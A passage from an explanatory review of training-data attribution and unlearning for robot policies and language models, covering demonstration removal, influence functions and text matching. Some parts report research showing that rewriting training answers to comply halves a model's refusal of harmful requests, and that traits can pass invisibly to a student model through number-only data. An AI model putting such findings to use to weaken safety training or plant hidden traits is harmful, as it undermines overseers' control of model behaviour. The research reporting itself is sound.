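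In an extreme case from a separate comparison of 14 editing methods in simulation, one method brought the AUC within 0.008 of the retrained value but destroyed the policy. The robot showed no sign of having learned from a particular person because it could no longer do anything.

*Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* therefore requires an edit to match retraining in both behaviour (how the policy moves in given situations) and evidence (the AUC and the size of the errors). The team retrained ACT 19 times and tested whether each edited policy could be told apart from the 19 retrained ones. Every edited policy was more unusual than all 19, which gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. Redirect came closest to the retrained policies. Such a test can show that an edit differs from retraining, but it can't prove that the two match, because another test might find a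 difference that this one missed.

The π0.5 results show why behaviour has to be measured separately from task success. Further training on the good demonstrations brought successes back up to 18 out of 20, but the model's movements in recorded situations went only 4.6% of the way towards those of the retrained model. All three edits left the AUC at 1.000, compared with 0.558 after retraining. The edits also failed to remove a less obvious effect of the faulty demonstrations. The robot's grasp angle on the cup varied by 6 to 9 degrees with every edit but by less than 1 degree after retraining.

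Twenty trials are also too few to rule out a harmful behaviour. Even the unedited π0.5 placed the cup correctly from two of the starting positions, so an owner who tested only those would have found nothing wrong.

### How far the cup results go

The faulty demonstrations suited redirect because they began like the good ones and went wrong at a recognisable point. But in a simulated block-pushing task, the faulty demonstrations were mirror images of good ones from start to finish, and only 3.65% of their frames combined an ordinary situation with a wrong action. The team had decided beforehand that redirect needed at least 5%, so they didn't use it there.

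The real-robot results come from one cup task, and the researchers recorded the demonstrations themselves. They tested the policies one after another instead of alternating them, so gradual changes in the equipment could have affected the comparison. With 20 trials per policy, 18 successes can't be distinguished from 20, but that doesn't show the policies are equally good. The study also assumes a known dataset small enough to retrain on. For π0.5, the study covers only what the add-on module learned, not what the model learned in pretraining.

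Gradient ascent produced lower relative errors when the team repeated it on two more ACT policies, trained the same way from different random seeds. After the same number of steps, the errors were 0.91 and 1.19, compared with 1.83 for the first policy. The AUC stayed high, at 0.913 and 0.863. On both policies, the movements at the turning point became more like a retrained policy's. The team traces the differing errors to a rule that uses the policy's own errors to limit how far the edit goes.

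### Who can detect the traces?

The cup study's test requires access to the network's training error, which a person who asks for removal will rarely have. But a robot's movements can be enough to tell whether a demonstration was used in training. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models further on half of the demonstrations in the LIBERO benchmark. They then gave the models images and instructions from both halves and compared the predicted movements with the recorded ones. This comparison distinguished the two halves from a single moment of a demonstration, with an average AUC of 0.92 for OpenVLA and 0.97 for a version of π0.

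OpenVLA's predicted movements followed one another more smoothly on demonstrations it had trained on than on others. This difference alone identified whole training demonstrations with an AUC of 0.999, without using the recorded movements. Models like OpenVLA are unusually easy to test because developers often train them many times over on a small set of demonstrations.

Someone who kept a copy of a recording could check whether a company had trained a robot on it, if they could feed the recording's images to the robot's model. Peng and colleagues point out both this use and a privacy risk, because a stranger with the same recording could find out that a household or a patient was in the training data.

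How much the traces matter depends on why the owner removed the demonstrations. If the owner wanted to stop the robot from toppling cups, redirect achieved most of that. If a person withdrew consent, it is hard to say that the influence of their recordings has been removed when the policy still fits them almost as closely as before.

### Removing a person who corrected the robot

When a robot learns from several people in turn, the problem from the earlier example of Anna and Ben arises, where Ben would have made different corrections without Anna. *Who Taught the Robot That?* studied this in two simulated tasks. In one, a robot carries an object through a high or low gap in a wall. In the other, an arm with three joints places an object on a shelf. Three simulated users with different preferences each corrected the robot in four sessions. After each session, the program trained the policy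 on a mixture of the new corrections, older ones and the original demonstrations.

Because the users were programs, the researchers could get the counterfactual policy by rerunning the whole deployment without one user. Nobody can do this with real people, who would have to repeat weeks of corrections with a different robot. The researchers also did the rerun with new random seeds to measure how much the results varied by chance.

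They then compared two ways of removing a user. One-pass retraining deletes the user's corrections and trains the original policy on the remaining ones, mixed together. Replay goes back to the policy saved just before the user's first session and repeats every later training update except that user's, in the original order and with the same random seeds.

When users corrected the robot by taking full control, replay came as close to the counterfactual policy as training noise allowed. In the gap task, the distance between one-pass retraining and the counterfactual policy was 1.30 times the noise floor.

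One-pass retraining falls short even when the remaining users' corrections don't reflect the removed user's influence. The researchers tested this by having every user correct the original robot instead of one that others had already taught, so no correction could depend on anyone else's. One-pass retraining still ended up 1.30 times the noise floor away. For the arm, the same change reduced its error by only 26%.

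The main cause was the order of training. Half of each training batch came from the current session, so the deployed robot learned the latest corrections last. One-pass retraining loses this order and favours whoever comes first in each round of sessions. It moved the robot towards A's preferences when the order was A, B, C, and towards C's when the order was C, B, A. Replaying the sessions in a shuffled order also gave a worse result. Giving each session the weight it had during deployment didn't help, because the weights don't restore the order.

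Training order also affects unlearning in language models. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained copies of the same model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical steps to each copy to unlearn one of the datasets. The copies diverged within a few steps, and those trained on that dataset last were generally the slowest to forget it.

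They also prove, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent makes such differences grow exponentially. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each step of ascent moves it 10% further from the value that best fits the unwanted example. The gap between two copies of the model then grows by 10% per step and is about 117 times as large after 50 steps, so the copies can't both end up close to the same retrained model. The proof covers only methods that use only the data to be forgotten, so it doesn't rule out replay, which trains on the rest of the data.

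### How nudges carry one person's influence into another's corrections

Replay worked much less well when users only nudged the robot, because a nudge records a mixture of the robot's action and the person's. Suppose Anna has taught the robot to move the cup 2 cm to the left at a certain point, where it would otherwise have gone straight ahead. Ben wants it to move 2 cm to the right and nudges it with a strength of 0.3. The stored correction is

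$$0.7\times(-2)+0.3\times 2=-0.8\ \text{cm}$$

Ben pushed to the right, but the log records his correction as a move to the left. Without Anna's corrections, the same nudge would have been stored as 0.6 cm to the right. When the owner removes Anna's corrections and replays the rest, the robot still learns from Ben's −0.8 and keeps part of what it learned from Anna.

In the gap task, at nudge strengths from 0.2 to 0.6, replay produced a policy that differed from the counterfactual policy by more than training noise can explain. One-pass retraining did no better at these strengths, and removed no more of the user's influence than leaving the robot unchanged.

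The researchers also tried to rebuild the corrections. The log stores the robot's own action, so the program can calculate that Ben changed it by 1.2 cm, from −2 to −0.8, and add this change to what the robot does during the replay. If the robot now goes straight ahead, the rebuilt correction is +1.2 cm. That is twice what Ben would have produced without Anna, because he would have pushed less hard against a robot that was less wrong. In this example +1.2 is closer to the right value than −0.8, but in the simulations rebuilding gave worse results than plain replay at every strength.

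Even knowing what each user really wanted wasn't enough to remove everything the robot had learned from the removed demonstrations. With weaker nudges, using this knowledge removed about half of the leftover preference but hardly changed how far the robot's actions were from the counterfactual policy's. Anna had also affected where Ben corrected the robot, and the log doesn't record what he would have done in situations he never saw.

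### Continuing without the person

Ignoring a harmful user from now on, while the others keep teaching, may not remove everything the robot learned from that user. In one experiment, a harmful user had taught the robot to put the object down outside the goal and to use a gap that everyone else disliked. The remaining users soon corrected where the robot put the object down. The habit of using the gap shrank to 15% of its original size and stayed there, because the program kept reusing the harmful user's old corrections in training. When the researchers deleted those corrections and changed nothing else, that habit fell to 2%.

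Habits that remain after a demonstration is removed can also affect privacy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots built on large pretrained models, describes how anyone who can run a personalised robot may be able to infer its user's preferences from what it does, without a copy of anyone's recordings.

More drastic methods made the robot perform worse. On the arm task, gradient ascent reduced the success rate from 76% to 54%. Another method gave each user a separate add-on module, so that removal would only mean deleting it. The success rate fell to 2% because the modules had learned to work together.

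### Can the log show who taught a behaviour?

Identifying the user responsible for a behaviour was harder than removing a user. *Who Taught the Robot That?* simulated six users with random preferences and measured each user's true influence on three behaviours, such as the robot's average speed, by rerunning the whole deployment without that user and seeing how much the behaviour changed. The researchers then tried to rank the users by influence using only the log.

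Each attempt's score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. When users took over control, removing each user by replay scored 0.25. Counting how many of each user's corrections pushed the robot in the relevant direction scored 0.24, without the roughly 18,000 training steps that replay needed. A method related to influence functions, but needing less computation, estimates each user's effect from the logged parameter changes. It scored only 0.11.

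Replay correctly identified the most influential user in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 17% for counting. When one of three users was clearly harmful, replay identified that user in 85% to 95% of runs. So the log may be good enough to find someone who is spoiling the robot's work, but not to divide responsibility among people with ordinary differences in taste.

Part of the low score may be due to noise in the "true" influence, which came from a single rerun per user. Training noise affects the whole study, because removing a user typically changed the robot by only 1.0 to 1.75 times the noise floor. The results therefore depend on averages over many runs. The simulated users were perfectly consistent, and the policies were small networks that received positions instead of images. The membership test found no trace of users in most of these policies, but that is weak evidence about larger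 ones such as ACT.

Replay also needs a log of everyone's corrections and of the order and random seeds of the training updates. The removed person's data are in that log and in every policy saved after their first session, so the owner also has to delete those once the replay is finished.

### What this suggests for a policy that looks up examples

Neither study tested a nearest-neighbour policy, so what follows is an inference from how such a policy works.

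If a robot looks up demonstrations in a memory, using a fixed encoder that was not trained on them, deleting a demonstration leaves exactly the memory that would exist if that demonstration had never been recorded. The edited policy is therefore identical to one retrained without the demonstration, with no differences due to training noise or data order. A membership test, which checks whether a demonstration was used, should also give the same result for both policies. Before the deletion, the test would be very easy, because a robot that copies its nearest example repeats the recorded movement exactly when shown the recorded image.

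An encoder trained on the demonstrations, like VINN's, may still keep traces, and so may backups and old lists of neighbours.

Corrections from several people are still a problem. If the owner deletes Anna's entries, Ben's correction of −0.8 stays in the memory and will keep shifting the cup to the left.

A lookup policy makes the affected corrections easier to find. If the program logs the neighbours behind each action, the owner can list every nudge that Ben gave while the robot was copying Anna's entries, and ask him to repeat them. The list should also include any nudges Ben gave while the robot was copying those nudges, since Anna's influence can pass through them. The owner still can't recover the corrections Ben would have given in situations that the robot never reached because of Anna's entries.

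## Can a large model's behaviour be traced through a known training set?

Tracing a large model's behaviour is difficult even for an engineer who has every example it trained on. The gradients take a lot of computation and storage, thousands of examples may contribute to one behaviour, and an example's effect depends on when it appeared in training. An engineer can also easily find an example that matches the behaviour but didn't cause it.

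### A gradient for every recorded moment

*ATHENA* applies CUPID's method to π0 itself, which has 3.3 billion parameters. The training set for its simulated experiments contains 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks, or about 560,500 recorded moments. The gradient for one moment has one number for each parameter and takes up about 13 gigabytes, so storing the gradients for all the moments would take more than 7 petabytes.

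Shortening each gradient to 4,096 numbers, as TRAK does, reduces the storage to about 9 gigabytes. But the program still has to compute each full gradient first, and this used so much memory that a 140-gigabyte graphics card could process only one moment at a time. The whole calculation would have taken about 8,000 hours on one card.

*ATHENA* avoids building the full gradient. In a linear layer, which multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights, the gradient for each weight is one input multiplied by one error signal. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but two lists of 1,000 numbers determine its whole gradient. The program shortens the lists first and multiplies them afterwards:

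$$\bar g=\big(P_{\text{out}}^{\top}\delta\big)\big(P_{\text{in}}^{\top}x\big)^{\top}$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $\delta$ is the list of error signals, and the two matrices $P$ shorten these lists. If each list shrinks to 8 numbers, the result has 64 numbers and takes about 16,000 multiplications to compute, whereas shortening the full gradient to 64 numbers would take 64 million.

The method also simplifies the matrix that replaces the Hessian, keeping only the directions in which the shortened gradients vary most. This cut the time spent on the matrix from 50 hours to 2.5, while the new way of computing gradients cut the time spent on them from about 8,005 hours to 23. The total fell from 8,054.6 hours to 25.7, a factor of about 313. These figures don't include the time spent running the robot to collect the attempts that the scores depend on.

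### Fifty tasks in one ranking

When a model learns many tasks together, selecting demonstrations by a single influence ranking can remove most of those for one task. In a real-robot experiment with six tasks and 120 demonstrations of each, using one ranking to keep two thirds of the data left 115 demonstrations of picking fruit but only 13 of stacking bowls. The tasks differ in length and movement, so the sizes of their influence scores aren't comparable.

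*ATHENA* therefore gives each demonstration two scores, one for its effect on attempts at its own task and one for its effect on attempts at the others. It converts both to rankings between 0 and 1 and multiplies them. A demonstration with rankings of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.45, slightly less than the 0.49 for one with 0.7 on both. The combined score is useful for choosing a balanced training set, but it doesn't describe any particular failure. Someone asking why the robot dropped a bowl would need the separate influences on that attempt, which the program calculates as an intermediate step.

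The table shows π0's average success rate on the 50 simulated tasks after the lowest-ranked demonstrations were removed and the model was trained again.

| Demonstrations removed | Ordinary scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 44.7% | 17.7% |
| 25% | 42.0% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 43.4% | 17.3% |
| 75% | 35.4% | 12.4% |
| 90% | 23.9% | 9.7% |

Half of the demonstrations were enough to match the full set. The improvements over the full set are less certain. Removing 25% gave worse results than removing 10% or 50%, which suggests that results vary by a point or two by chance.

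On the real robot, the model succeeded in 60% of 150 attempts when trained on all 720 demonstrations and 68% when trained on the two thirds that *ATHENA* selected, a difference of only 12 successes. Training on a random two thirds gave 50%, and keeping the shortest demonstrations, a common way to select for quality, gave 47.3%. So the evidence that selecting by *ATHENA*'s scores works better than selecting at random is stronger than the evidence that removing data improved the robot.

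The same selections also helped π0.5, a related model. With 10% of the demonstrations removed, its success rate in ordinary scenes rose from 57.0% to 67.3%. But four tasks account for more than 60% of that gain, and the model trained on the full set did surprisingly badly on them. It pressed a bell in 6% of ordinary scenes but 85% of randomised ones, which should be harder. That training run may have had a problem other than bad demonstrations.

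All of this concerns fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks. *ATHENA* doesn't trace anything π0 learned in pretraining.

### Influence in language models

Researchers have tried tracing on a much larger scale with language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended influence estimates to models with up to 52 billion parameters (the previous record was 300 million). It used EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer using much smaller matrices. TrackStar (Chang et al., 2024) compresses gradients into fewer dimensions and scales them to the same length, so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate the ranking.

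Early results were mixed. TrackStar was worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, at finding training text that stated a given fact. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had reached a minimum. They also raised the more basic problem that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily lead to a corresponding change in its behaviour.

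Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested the methods against retraining in *Under the Influence* (2026). They chose four grammatical patterns, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", and a set of facts about the world. For each pattern, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text with the sentences containing that pattern removed. They then took test sentences that only the first model got right and checked whether the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern.

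The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). With the best method, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern for the easiest of the four, but only 30% did for "himself" and similar words, which keyword search found perfectly. For facts, influence did better than keyword search but reached only 35% on one collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia.

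These figures come from comparing each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence with its influence on an incorrect one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, influence on the correct sentence alone wasn't enough. A robot's owner could make a similar comparison by recording the right action for the moment the robot failed, then looking for demonstrations that favour the wrong action over the right one.

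A sentence that doesn't contain a pattern can help a model learn it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the most influential Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Some of these may have taught the model which answers are common. Others may have scored highly because scaling gradients to the same length favours very short texts, even ones like "Buenos Aires, October 23." that state no fact about the city.

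The retraining also showed that some facts depended little on the sentences that stated them. The full Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the facts that its training text supported. The team removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model. The new model did not know 261 of those facts but still knew about 400. The filters probably missed some relevant sentences, and because the test was multiple choice, the model could sometimes rely on which answers were common. Even so, deleting every sentence that seems to teach a fact may not remove it.

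### Matching words in the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach that works on a complete training set. It searches a model's training data for word-for-word matches to passages in the model's answer. It works with the OLMo models, whose training data are public. The largest model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

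The search is fast because the program prepares an index in advance. It sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. To find a phrase, the program can repeatedly halve the part of the list it still has to search, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. When a model has answered a question, the system does the following:

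1. It finds the longest matching passage starting at each point in the answer and drops passages contained in longer ones.
2. It keeps the passages least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their words are. An answer of 460 tokens keeps 23 passages.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

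The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer, without a graphics card. A user who reads that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can see documents containing those words and often open the original web page. This helps users check a claim, but Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

If twenty pages contain the same sentence about the Space Needle, deleting the one the search shows will probably not change what the model says. The model may also have learned the fact from pages that word it differently, which the search can't find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness with computer code. Renaming the variables breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

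The highlighting can also mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging overlapping matches can create a passage that never appears in full in the training text. If one document contains "put the cup on the" and another contains "on the red coaster", the system can highlight "put the cup on the red coaster", even though neither document contains the whole phrase.

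Matches may also be mostly in parts of an answer the user isn't asking about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgments. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Most people would want the decision explained, but it may be only a word or two, which leaves little to match.

Robot movements are lists of measured numbers, so two recordings will hardly ever match exactly. An engineer could instead search a vision-language-action model's demonstrations for similar images and movements, as a nearest-neighbour policy does. This would be easy with a known training set, but it would only show which demonstrations look similar. In the DataMIL experiments, the most helpful and most harmful examples often looked alike.

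### Early and late examples

The influence functions described so far use only the finished network, so they ignore when it trained on each example. Other methods follow the training run step by step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study methods that estimate what would happen if the model skipped an example $z$ at one step, $t^*$, and everything else stayed the same. The change in the loss on a test example $z'$ is approximately

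$$\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}\big(I-\eta_t H_t\big)\right]\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t^*})$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the size of step $t$), $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step, and $T$ is the end of training. The product in the middle describes how later training changes the example's effect. In a model with one parameter, if each later step reduces the effect by 1%, then 37% of it remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The same recording can therefore matter a lot near the end of training and very little near the beginning.

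This formula assumes the simplest training procedure, but most large models are trained with an optimiser called AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients. An example can also affect later steps through those averages. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with actual reruns of training. The table shows how well the estimated and true effects agreed, where 1 means they ranked the examples identically.

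| Model and learning rate | Simple formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, highest tested | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, lowest tested | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, highest tested | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, lowest tested | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The estimates were worse at higher learning rates and for examples used early in training, because small errors accumulate over the remaining steps. Even the corrected formula was only weakly predictive for Llama 3.2-1B at the highest learning rate, and that model has fewer than half as many parameters as π0.

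Deleting a recording is also a bigger change than skipping it once. With the training settings for *ATHENA*'s real robot, training would use each recorded moment two or three times on average. An engineer would have to add up the effects of skipping the recording each time, and the sum might not equal the effect of deleting it.

### Removing the most influential examples

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested whether removing influential examples would change a language model's habits. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on 25,000 documents and looked at seven habits, including writing in bold, presenting both sides of an argument and telling people that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they scored the documents in several ways, removed the top-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared it with one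 retrained after removing documents at random.

For most habits, none of the methods reliably did better than random removal. For example, removing the 2,500 documents with the highest scores didn't make the model tell people less often that their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with words such as "feelings" or "concern". Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Removing the selected documents reduced refusals, and adding such documents to a training set of coding problems brought refusals back.

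A separate experiment showed that removing documents can work when the cause is confined to one part of the data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on the mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. They then removed 6,000 documents, chosen in different ways, and retrained the model.

| How they chose the 6,000 documents | Risky documents removed | Harmful answers |
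|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in the network's activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading them | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

Influence scores were hardly better than chance here, even though they found 71% of the risky documents. A language model that read the documents found nearly all of them. If a person can describe the fault, searching directly for examples of it may be better than calculating influence. For a robot, that could mean searching the recordings for every release beside the coaster.

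Rosser and Lee suggest two reasons why removing documents failed for most habits. The influence may be spread thinly over all the documents, or the model may have learned the habits before fine-tuning, which then brought them out. Most of the habits appeared after training on coding or reasoning problems alone, which supports the second explanation, although refusals didn't increase. Removal also worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model, which had seen less of this kind of text. Their fine-tuning was much smaller than OLMo's normal training, so the results may not apply to the full process.

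Either explanation could apply to a robot built on a large pretrained model, but robot faults can also come from a small, identifiable set of demonstrations. For example, π0.5 learned to topple cups from 30 faulty recordings.

### Changing examples instead of deleting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting influential training examples with changing the same examples in other ways. They fine-tuned four language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters and measured how often the models declined to answer questions that had no reliable answer. For each model, they used influence scores to select 2.5% of the training examples. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and retrained the model.

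Deleting or doubling examples had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers worked much better. The models declined questions more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when they were attempts. Rewriting influential examples also had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows one 7-billion-parameter model's score on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. Higher scores are better, and the unchanged model scored 0.841. The influential examples here are those that should have strengthened refusal.

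| Change | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the answers to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting influential examples did less damage than deleting random ones, but rewriting the answers in the influential examples to comply halved the score. Rewriting those answers to refuse made the model refuse more harmless requests.

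The cup example helps explain why rewriting frames has more effect than deleting them. Suppose 1,000 frames all move the cup 2 cm to the right and the policy uses their average. Deleting 25 frames leaves the average at 2 cm, because the other 975 show the same movement. Rewriting those 25 as 4 cm to the left reduces the average to 1.85 cm to the right. The 25 frames were no more responsible for the original movement than the rest, but changing their actions gave the policy new information. A successful rewrite therefore doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour.

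Rewriting doesn't always work either. Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from their documents, and the retrained model used bold just as often. The result needs replicating, but it is what one would expect if the model had learned the habit earlier.

### Using a long list of weak influences

If a mistake comes from one bad demonstration, the owner can watch the recording, see what went wrong and delete it. A list of 500 demonstrations that each had a slight influence is much harder to use, because every recording on it may be correct. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by how useful it is for decisions about training data, and that its distinctive use is explanation. For a robot's owner, the list is useful if it helps them decide what to remove, relabel or record.

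One way to use it is to look for something the influential demonstrations have in common. In *ATHENA*'s bowl-stacking task, about a third of the demonstrations started with the left arm and the rest with the right. Both ways worked, but the trained robot sometimes sent its arms towards different bowls at once and got stuck. No single demonstration shows this problem, but sorting the influential ones by which arm moved first might reveal it. When a program selected demonstrations by influence, the success rate rose from 56% to 68%, but nobody tested whether a person could have found the pattern.

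Before deleting a group like this, an engineer should retrain once without it and once without an equally large random group, removing the same number of demonstrations of each task both times. If the robot improves only when the influential group is missing, the engineer has good reason to remove it. If both robots improve equally, the list hasn't identified a cause.

The owner can still use the list to decide where to teach. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that influential examples can be good places to change what a model learns, even when deleting them does little. For a robot, the owner could record the right action in situations like those on the list, or relabel the stored actions if they are wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this on a robot. The new actions would also have to be right for those situations, because relabelling a good demonstration to cancel a fault elsewhere would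 teach the robot a new mistake.

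## What can be traced when the training data are unknown or were never demonstrations?

The researchers in the previous section had the data their models were trained on, but a robot's owner usually doesn't. Someone who buys a robot that runs on a large pretrained model has the robot, any recordings they add, and perhaps the model's parameters. Much of the robot's behaviour may come from data they will never see, and some of it from data in which nobody performed the task.

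### Training data described only by kind

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a vision-language-action model that can do many household tasks without further training. The paper lists the kinds of data the model learned from: demonstrations on many different robots, people's corrections, attempts by earlier models, public robot datasets, videos filmed from a person's point of view, and images and text from the web. The list gives an owner a general idea of the model's origins but doesn't identify any individual recording.

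Even developers who have the training data can find it hard to say what is in them. The robot model π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The company's announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), says the model performs "tasks that were never seen in its training data". Ai and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They collected no robot demonstrations of this task, but acknowledge that related skills may appear elsewhere in the data, under a different label or as part of another task. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the team found two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus some data from the public dataset DROID. If the robot pushes the drawer in crooked, it may have learned this from those episodes or from many recordings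 of ordinary drawers.

The developers can at least retrain the model without some of its data. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short tasks that nobody had demonstrated, the version without the varied data did significantly worse. This is leave-out attribution that removes a fifth of the data at once. It helps a developer decide what data to collect, but an owner can't use it to find a faulty recording.

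Disclosure rules don't provide that detail either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, following an official template. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, for example by naming the main data collections and describing the other sources. The preamble also mentions the need to protect trade secrets. The template therefore covers, among other things, types of data, large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains.

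A summary like this might help a publisher find out whether a developer used its website. For a robot, the summary could list thousands of home recordings as one private dataset, without showing which of them included someone putting down a cup. It is also unclear whether every robot model counts as general-purpose under the Act. Even a complete list of recordings would not be enough to calculate influence, which requires the recordings themselves and the model's parameters.

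### Data inherited from another model

π0.7 didn't start from scratch. Its image-and-language network began as Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. While it works, it can also receive pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These come from a separate model that began as BAGEL, an image generator with 14 billion parameters. The robot's movements can therefore depend on data that other organisations chose. VINN's encoder posed the same problem on a smaller scale, since it had learned from ImageNet before it saw any doors.

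Ai and colleagues had recordings of robots taking food from a fridge to a microwave, but collected none of the reverse. When they asked π0.7 to take food from the microwave to the fridge, it succeeded only with the generated pictures. They attribute its success to what the image generator had learned from the web. An owner searching the robot recordings for the source of this behaviour would find robots moving food in the opposite direction.

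Some of a robot model's training data can remain unknown even when the robot data are public. OpenVLA learned its movements from the public Open X-Embodiment collection, but it was built on Llama 2, a language model whose training text Meta has not released.

The generated pictures offer a partial trace because a program can save them. Suppose the robot puts a cup beside the coaster instead of on it. If the picture also showed the cup beside the coaster, the mistake probably came from the image generator or the instruction it received. If the picture showed the cup on the coaster, the owner should look at how the robot moved.

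### Behaviour learned from the robot's own attempts

Some robot behaviour comes from trial and error. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the same company describes a model that first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then practised folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. The method, called RECAP, repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
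2. A second network, called the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds.
3. The program uses these predictions to label each recorded action "positive" or "negative", then trains the policy on the actions together with their labels. When the robot works, the program gives it the label "positive", so that it favours the better actions.

The label depends on a quantity called the advantage:

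$$A=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Each step has a reward $r$ of −1, and the value function $V$ is minus the predicted number of remaining steps. Suppose the prediction is 100 steps, and 50 steps later it is 30. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100, or 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. The action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task.

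Amin and colleagues tested whether this could stop their robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down, which it often did. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Nobody had to find the demonstrations that caused the fault, and the repair can't be traced to any demonstration.

The new behaviour still comes from recorded attempts, so engineers can ask which of them it depends on. But they can't judge an attempt without the labels the value function gave it. A failed attempt with negative labels may help the robot, so deleting it could make the policy worse. If the value function wrongly gave a collar-down fold positive labels, the recording is still accurate, and deleting it won't stop the value function from labelling the next such fold the same way.

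π0.7 uses labels in a similar way. Its training data include each episode's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and marks on the parts that contain mistakes. When the robot works, the program requests quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, Ai and colleagues found that adding lower-quality demonstrations kept improving the policy if it had these labels, but could make it worse without them. For such a model, marking a faulty recording as a mistake might be a better repair than deleting it, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

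Some of π0.7's training data came from π∗0.6's attempts during reinforcement learning. Tracing π0.7's behaviour might therefore lead to a recording of another robot controlled by π∗0.6, and explaining that robot's movement would also require π∗0.6's training data.

### Traits that the data don't visibly contain

When one model learns from another, it can pick up traits people wouldn't find by looking at the data. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a student, another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student may become more likely to name the cat as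 its favourite animal, although its training data contained only numbers.

Researchers disagree about how general this is. Nief and colleagues think it is a side effect of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on module instead of the whole model. LoRA keeps a table of weights $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow tables:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

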